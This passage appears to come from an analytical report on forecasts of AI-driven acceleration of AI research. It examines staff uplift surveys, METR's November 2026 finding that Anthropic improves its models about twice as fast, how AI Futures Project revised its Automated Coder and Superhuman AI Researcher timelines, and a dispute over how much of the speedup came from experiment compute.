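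The two surveys aren't directly comparable, however. The 1.25x is a median, while the 4x is a geometric mean. Using the geometric mean of the six Sonnet 4.5 answers, 1.35x, lengthens the corrected doubling time from 3.5 months to about 4. Starting from the 1.5x in Anthropic's other 2025 survey would lengthen it to nearly 5. The respondents also differed. In a footnote, Lifland and colleagues say the Sonnet 4.5 group was chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, but Anthropic reports that selection for the Opus 4.5 survey, not the Sonnet 4.5 one. The median reported speedup didn't grow between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

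Estimates from outside Anthropic suggest slower growth. Greenblatt's figure for labor uplift rose from 1.3x for Opus 4.5 to 1.7x in the estimate cited in August, so uplift minus 1 had a doubling time of about seven months, counting from the model's release. Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey expected much slower growth still. They estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, and they forecast 2.5x for March 2027. At that pace, uplift minus 1 takes about 20 months to double, and the formula gives an AC in late 2033. The respondents were estimating value rather than coding speed, and many of them didn't work at leading AI companies. But like the forecasters, they were extrapolating from their own experience, and their answers imply an AC date more than five years later than the forecasters'.

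### When an exaggerated survey still gives the right growth rate

Kokotajlo assumed that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, yet he still used their answers to estimate growth. This is reasonable if they exaggerate by the same proportion each time. Suppose that

reported (uplift − 1) = b × true (uplift − 1)

with the same b in every survey. To find the growth rate, we divide a later answer by an earlier one, and b cancels. If b is 3, the reported 1.25x and 4x correspond to true uplifts of 1.08x and 2x. Both the reported and the true series grow twelvefold, so their doubling times are identical. The exaggeration affects only the starting level, and moves the date by D × log₂ b. With a five-month doubling time and b equal to 3, a forecaster who believed the 4x would put the AC about eight months too early.

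Amodei's figures fit this pattern. In the same interview, he said the speedup had been about 5% six months earlier. If it rose from 5% to between 15% and 20% in that time, it doubled every three to four months. That is close to the corrected doubling time from the staff surveys, although his estimates of the speedup itself are far lower than those in the surveys. This is weak evidence because he was recalling a very small number. If the earlier speedup had been 8%, the doubling time would have been between four and a half and seven months.

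The argument fails if b changes. If employees exaggerated twice as much in April 2026 as in September 2025, true growth was sixfold instead of twelvefold, and the corrected doubling time rises from 3.5 months to nearly 5. There are reasons to think b might have risen. The Sonnet 4.5 group gave their estimates after a structured two-hour trial. By April, more people were running several agents at once, which makes it harder to judge how long the work would have taken by hand. Excitement about an unusually strong new model could also have inflated the estimates. Kokotajlo's choice of 5 months allows for about this much growth in b, although he didn't give that as his reason.

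The result also depends on applying the bias to uplift minus 1 rather than to the whole speed. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated their whole speed by a factor of about 1.5. If we divide the Anthropic answers by 1.5, the 4x becomes 2.7x and the 1.25x becomes 0.83x. Uplift minus 1 is then negative at the start, so it has no doubling time. We don't know which kind of error Anthropic's employees make. The choice hardly matters when uplift is large, but it matters a great deal for the low starting value, which the growth estimate depends on.

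### From faster engineers to no engineers

A reader commenting at AI Futures Project objected to forecasting the AC by extrapolating uplift. The reader argued that a multiplier on engineers' work still gives zero when there are no engineers, so evidence that AI can work without engineers should count for far more than evidence that it makes them faster. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually and will eventually do all of it, so uplift is a fair measure of how close it is to that point.

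Amdahl's law supports part of this reply. If engineers code 20 times as fast, the coding they still have to do themselves can take at most 5% of the time that all their coding used to take, so uplift can't get that high while people do a large share of the work. But the remaining 5% might be indispensable. If only people can decide how the parts of a large system should fit together, a company with a 20x uplift could still be unable to dismiss its engineers, and the AC would not have arrived.

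The full AI Futures Model excludes this possibility by assumption. The forecasters set the upper limit of its automation curve above 100%, so that AI can do every coding task at some finite level of capability. If the limit were exactly 100%, some important tasks would always remain for people. Lifland and colleagues consider that unrealistic, and it would be surprising if AI could never do some part of coding. But the forecast also depends on AI learning to do the last tasks about as quickly as the uplift trend implies.

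The reader replied that a programmer who plans a component and hands it to an AI is in a different position from a manager who asks for a result and gets a working system. One way to measure the difference would be to look at how much coding experience people have at small companies that successfully release software. On further thought, the reader decided that 32x could be too low or too high. Programmers might get far beyond 32x before any manager was ready to do without them. Or their uplift might stall while people who can't code got more and more from AI, and companies could then stop needing programmers well before 32x.

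Halstead is also concerned that the uplift trend could slow before the AC is reached. Unreliable reasoning and poor alignment with what users want already limit how much engineers can delegate, and the current trend includes that effect. But if these problems are fixed more slowly than technical skill improves, they could become the main bottleneck and slow the trend.

### Three methods with similar dates

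The full model differs from the simple formula in ways that mostly bring the date forward. Uplift grows faster than exponentially as it approaches the AC, and AI's help with research speeds up the growth of effective compute, so the research speedup multiplier is still part of a feedback loop. According to the reader who quoted the model's website, Kokotajlo's uplift-based forecast has a median of October 2027, seven months earlier than the simple calculation. The feedback loop accounts for only part of those seven months, because the full model also uses its own projections for computing power and staff, and its median comes from many runs with varied inputs.

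The third method uses revenue to estimate how capable the AC would be. A leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first reached the AC, and convert that figure to a score on the index. They expect revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to five- to sevenfold. Several readers distrusted this method because a company can earn more from wider adoption or favorable financing without a better model, and earn less when competitors cut their prices.

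Kokotajlo found it striking that the uplift, time-horizon and revenue methods all gave nearly the same date for the AC, and this made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results beforehand. The forecasters add that they may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his own values. The three methods also share the same projections of computing power and research progress, so if those projections are too fast, all three dates would be too early but still agree.

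| Forecaster | Median before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 80% range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Halstead | | | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

Kokotajlo moved the model's combined result one month earlier to reflect how closely events were following AI 2027. Lifland again moved his date later, for the same reasons as in December. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of the AC by January 2030 to 60%.

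Both earlier medians moved by about half a year in August, compared with a year and a half or more in April. Since the methods agreed, changing the preferred one had little immediate effect on the date, but it changed which evidence could subsequently move it. After August, a higher uplift or a shorter doubling time directly brought the forecast date for the AC closer.

The August dates also now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The forecasters' earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about the question, and some had assumed no slowdown. Part of the half-year shift could therefore come from the clearer definition, although they don't estimate how much. Because of this condition, November 2027 is not the date by which Kokotajlo gives the AC an even chance of existing, and anyone who expects regulation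 or a voluntary pause would need to add time to it.

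## What did METR's assessment of Anthropic change in November 2026?

METR's assessment moved AI Futures Project's forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) into 2027. After studying Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks, METR judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused most of the current acceleration. Even in the project's most aggressive August forecast, an AI-caused speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Outsiders can check only part of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

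### What METR had access to

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

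The data included scores for unreleased models, which can help with research inside the company before the public knows about them. As Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR didn't ask to try these models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records and staff.

METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could not publish key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Publishing everything might still have left room for disagreement, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

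### The benchmark evidence

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of test-takers together. A model can therefore get a score without taking every benchmark. AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

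METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate comes from fitting one straight line to scores before that date and another to scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. For example, the ratio would be 1.9 if scores rose by 10 points a year before the break and 19 points a year after it. By this estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in the year after the break as it would have made in two years at the old pace.

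The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index has no natural unit, so the analyst also has to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. An assumption that stretches the top of the scale makes recent gains look larger. When METR varied its assumptions, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's models also now solve nearly all the tasks in many benchmarks, which leaves fewer tasks to distinguish one model from the next.

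The ratio depends just as much on the earlier period. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. In the example, raising the old pace from 10 points a year to 13.6 would lower the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4. The other possibility is that competitors tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the ratio for Anthropic alone may be the better guide.

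Anthropic's unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the pace of progress. The data from public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the newer unreleased models make this explanation hard to defend. Including them also raises the estimated ratio to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

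METR also considered the redacted evidence in reaching its overall judgment of about 2x. Most, but not all, of the team agreed, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. The judgment covers only well-specified tasks, where an evaluator can say clearly whether a model has succeeded.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but it guesses that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. That estimate applies to October 2026, not to the whole year since progress sped up.

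The public evidence for this figure is thin. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. In informal Slack polls, they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average, but METR treats this as very loose evidence.

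AI still helped mostly by assisting people. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers this finding significant, but outsiders can't evaluate it because Anthropic redacted the details.

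### What Anthropic had said in August

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI help had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less definite private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

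In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It said the staff survey was too small and the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

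Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, quotes the relevant part of Anthropic's safety policy. It requires the company to judge whether overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and whether AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra believes it already has.

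METR's estimate doesn't quite establish that. It compares current progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. If the company improved faster at some earlier time, twice the average would be less than twice its fastest rate.

### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

METR's 2x is the pace of progress from all causes. To compare it with earlier forecasts, we have to remove the contribution of causes other than AI and then work backward to the research speedup multiplier and labor uplift. The table assumes that AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, that algorithms supply two-thirds of overall progress, and that labor has Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55. It does not account for diminishing returns.

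| Pace of progress | Pace with only AI's contribution | Research speedup multiplier | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.7x |
| 1.4x | 1.3x | 1.5x | 2.0x |
| 2x | 1.8x | 2.2x | 4.2x |
| 3x | 2.6x | 3.4x | 9.3x |

The range METR considers unsurprising therefore includes very different situations. At a multiplier of 1.3x, labor uplift would match Greenblatt's private estimate in August, and the forecasters would have had little to revise. At 2x, labor uplift would be more than twice that estimate, and the multiplier would already exceed the 1.9x that AI 2027 assumed for the end of 2026.

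Cotra's estimate is higher. She thinks doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and she widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain. She weights labor and compute equally, so this range implies a labor uplift of roughly 4x to 9x. Diminishing returns may have raised the requirement to about 10x by now.

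That is close to the 12x in the Slack polls, but the match is weak evidence because the figures in Anthropic's earlier staff surveys were much higher than outside estimates.

### How AI Futures Project arrived at 1.7x

Lifland and colleagues published their revised forecast on November 10, five days after METR's assessment, and warned that they might have made modeling errors in their haste. They estimate that METR's findings imply AI accelerated the pace of progress by 1.7x. Simple arithmetic gives about the same result. If AI caused 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is 2^0.8, or 1.74x. Taking 80% of the extra pace instead gives 1.8x for METR's overall judgment and 1.72x for the index's ratio of 1.9.

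They calculate that an acceleration of 1.7x is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had given less than a 4% chance that the acceleration would be at least 1.7x in November. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

When a result had such a low probability under a model, the model could be wrong or the measurement could be too high. Suppose a forecaster fully trusts the 4%, and thinks METR would be ten times as likely to publish these findings if the true acceleration were at least 1.7x than if it were lower. The chance that it is at least 1.7x then rises from 4% to only 29%. For that chance to reach 68%, METR would have to be 50 times as likely to publish them. A forecaster who accepts 1.7x therefore needs either great confidence in METR's judgment or doubts about the old model. Lifland and colleagues doubted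 their model and looked for reasons why it had been too slow.

### Six ways to forecast the SAR

Lifland and colleagues forecast the SAR with five simple methods and a filtered version of the AI Futures Model.

| Method | What it assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress continues without accelerating further | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Staff's self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
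| Automation levels | AI's share of Anthropic's research tasks keeps growing as it has | Late 2027 |
| Software uplift per index point | Each further point on the capabilities index adds more speedup than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | AI can keep accelerating its own software progress without more hardware | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | AI-caused acceleration is 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

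The research taste method shows that the forecast doesn't depend entirely on a growing feedback loop. Even if AI's help never increases, the SAR would arrive sooner than at the historical pace of research, because the current pace is well above it. The method gives two dates, one that allows for uncertainty in its inputs and one that doesn't.

Extrapolating labor uplift gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think the assumed exponential growth may be too slow, because it leaves out further automation, but that employees may also overstate the uplift. The method based on index points gives December if the self-reports are accurate and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier. The July date is earlier because the same speedup would have developed in less time.

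Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who made a similar extrapolation from Anthropic's automation data. Todd projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

These methods share much of their evidence. Several use Anthropic's reports about its own staff, and others start from METR's estimate or the capabilities index. If Anthropic's recent progress turns out to be temporary, most of the dates would be too early.

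For the filtered model, Lifland and colleagues ran the August model many times with the same range of possible inputs and discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for the SAR is February 2027, three months after the update. They also tried keeping only runs with an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026. This gave later dates because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months, though fast, is slower than the growth in most of the runs that reached 1.7x in November.

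Filtering assumes the 1.7x figure is correct, although METR allows for much lower values. It also relies on the least likely part of the August forecast, because runs reach 1.7x so early only if several of their inputs are unusually favorable. Those inputs also make the rest of the path fast. If the real cause is something the model leaves out, the selected runs may match November's pace for the wrong reasons and predict later progress poorly.

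### Why the August model may have been too slow

Lifland and colleagues considered changing the model's inputs and its structure, but reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidate changes concerns coding by AI close to the Automated Coder (AC) milestone.

In the December model, an AI-caused pace of 1.7x corresponds to a research speedup multiplier of about 2.05x if algorithms supply two-thirds of progress. In the earlier example with a 20x ceiling on gains from coding, coding help alone produces that multiplier only when AI does about 94% of coding tasks. If AI also had the research taste of a median researcher, which raises the average by about 12%, AI would still have to do about 90% of those tasks.

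Anthropic may have been much closer to fully automating coding in November than the forecasters had thought. Another possibility is that partly automated coding speeds up research more than the model allows, perhaps because researchers reorganize their work or because experiment compute limits them less than expected. If the first explanation is right, both the AC and the SAR are much closer. If the second is right, today's multiplier is higher but AI is not necessarily near either milestone, although faster research would still shorten the remaining wait.

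The forecasters concluded that the SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his median moved earlier by about a year or more. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the change.

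### The November 20 capability update

Ten days after the new forecasts, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The tests are relevant to research taste, the ability that separates an AC from a SAR.

METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its time horizon tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says that some abilities continue to improve exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

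Reinforcement learning may explain the difference. A computer can check automatically whether code passes its tests, so a developer can reward a model for thousands of correct solutions. It takes longer to judge whether a new research direction was a good choice. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models did worse on open-ended tasks.

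The evaluation test fits poorly with the filtered forecast, whose median run has AI matching the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Designing a useful evaluation is research, and researchers at METR do it regularly. If models are still poor at this work, more of the current speedup must come from coding and other well-specified tasks, and reaching the SAR would require further gains in judgment.

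But results on one kind of task can't show how good AI's research taste is in general. An AI might be bad at inventing evaluations but good at choosing the next training experiment, where it can learn from many past results. METR also tested public models, while Anthropic's researchers use stronger internal ones. The update is a reason to expect a longer interval between the AC and the SAR than the filtered model gives, but it isn't direct evidence against the acceleration METR found at Anthropic.

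### Tadepalli's objection: who bought the computers?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but experiment compute could still have contributed. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic bought enough experiment compute to keep up with its faster researchers, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half.

Some of METR's interviews fit this account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, reports that one researcher no longer felt limited by code, only by "ideas & compute". The summary gives the steps of the argument as follows, and the arithmetic is easy to check.

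Under Greenblatt's rule, if AI multiplies research labor by K and the company also multiplies experiment compute by K, software progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45, or K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labor supplies 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. This attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI's direct help, 36% to extra experiment compute, and the remaining 20% to the other causes in METR's assessment.

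Tadepalli assumes that the company would buy K times as much compute, restoring the old ratio of labor to compute. A company should buy computers until the last one adds only as much value as it costs, and under Greenblatt's rule, that added value depends on this ratio. The company should therefore restore the ratio if both the price of compute and the value of progress stay the same. But if it has a fixed research budget, under the same rule it should spend 45% on compute however productive its researchers become. So Tadepalli's argument requires a growing budget, or computers taken from other uses. Leading AI companies' rapid revenue growth makes a larger budget plausible, but doesn't show that it grew enough to buy K times as much compute.

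Tadepalli accepts that extra compute probably gets more expensive, because Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and customers. For labor to supply 80% of the combined gain, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling, and experiment compute would then grow only as K^0.29. He thinks such a steep rise is unlikely. He also doubts that Anthropic was simply slow to respond, since that would mean it had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. If labor and compute are stronger complements than in Greenblatt's rule, the company has even more reason to expand both.

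The claim that AI's share of the acceleration is below half is less secure. It holds only if labor's exponent is below 0.625. At 0.7, which Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible, the same calculation gives AI 56% of the acceleration. Tadepalli defends a low exponent with Epoch AI's estimates that companies spend more on research compute than on staff, but spending indicates each input's importance only if companies have already adjusted both to the best level.

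The result also depends on whether METR included extra experiment compute in the other 20%. If it did, dividing the 80% again counts some of that compute twice. Splitting the whole acceleration in Greenblatt's proportions would give AI 55%. The argument therefore supports a direct share of roughly half better than a firm limit of 50%.

**How much compute would the speedup have taken?** AI Futures Project's 1.7x corresponds to software progress about 2.05 times as fast. If labor and experiment compute grew by the same factor, each would have had to grow 2.05-fold beyond its previous trend. Growth along the trend wouldn't explain the acceleration because it already contributed to the old pace. If experiment compute had been tripling every year, Anthropic would have needed about six times as much after one year. A company whose total compute tripled could reach that level by raising the share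 used for experiments from 25% to about 50%.

That is a large change, and internal records could confirm or rule it out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. Compute allocation figures from before and after October 2025 would test Tadepalli's explanation much better than further argument about exponents.

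### Should the extra compute count as AI's effect?

Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted the extra compute as part of AI's contribution because the compute became useful only once AI had made researchers faster. That would be reasonable if the question is how much improvement AI caused. Suppose Ana's team buys more computers only because its coding tool produces more experiments to run. Without the tool, the team would have neither the extra experiments nor the extra computers, so the tool caused the whole improvement.

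The research speedup multiplier is a narrower measure because it holds compute fixed. It includes what Ana's team gains from using the tool on its existing computers, but not what the new computers add. In the Anthropic example, AI's direct effect on the overall pace would be about 1.3x instead of 1.7x. The implied labor uplift would then fall from 3.7x to 2.05x, giving a multiplier of 2.05^0.55, or about 1.5x.

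The choice affects the forecast because the AI Futures Model projects computing power separately. If the modelers attribute all of the 1.7x to AI's direct effect when part of it came from extra experiment compute, they overestimate how much AI helps researchers. The forecast then includes that overestimate and also adds the projected growth in compute.

Better models can be copied to speed up every researcher at once, but adding compute requires either new chips or a larger share of the existing ones. A company that has raised the share of its compute used for experiments from 25% to 50% can double it only once more, by giving up training and customers entirely. After that, its research compute can grow only as fast as its total supply. Tadepalli therefore thinks rules limiting research compute would slow AI development more than METR's attribution suggests.
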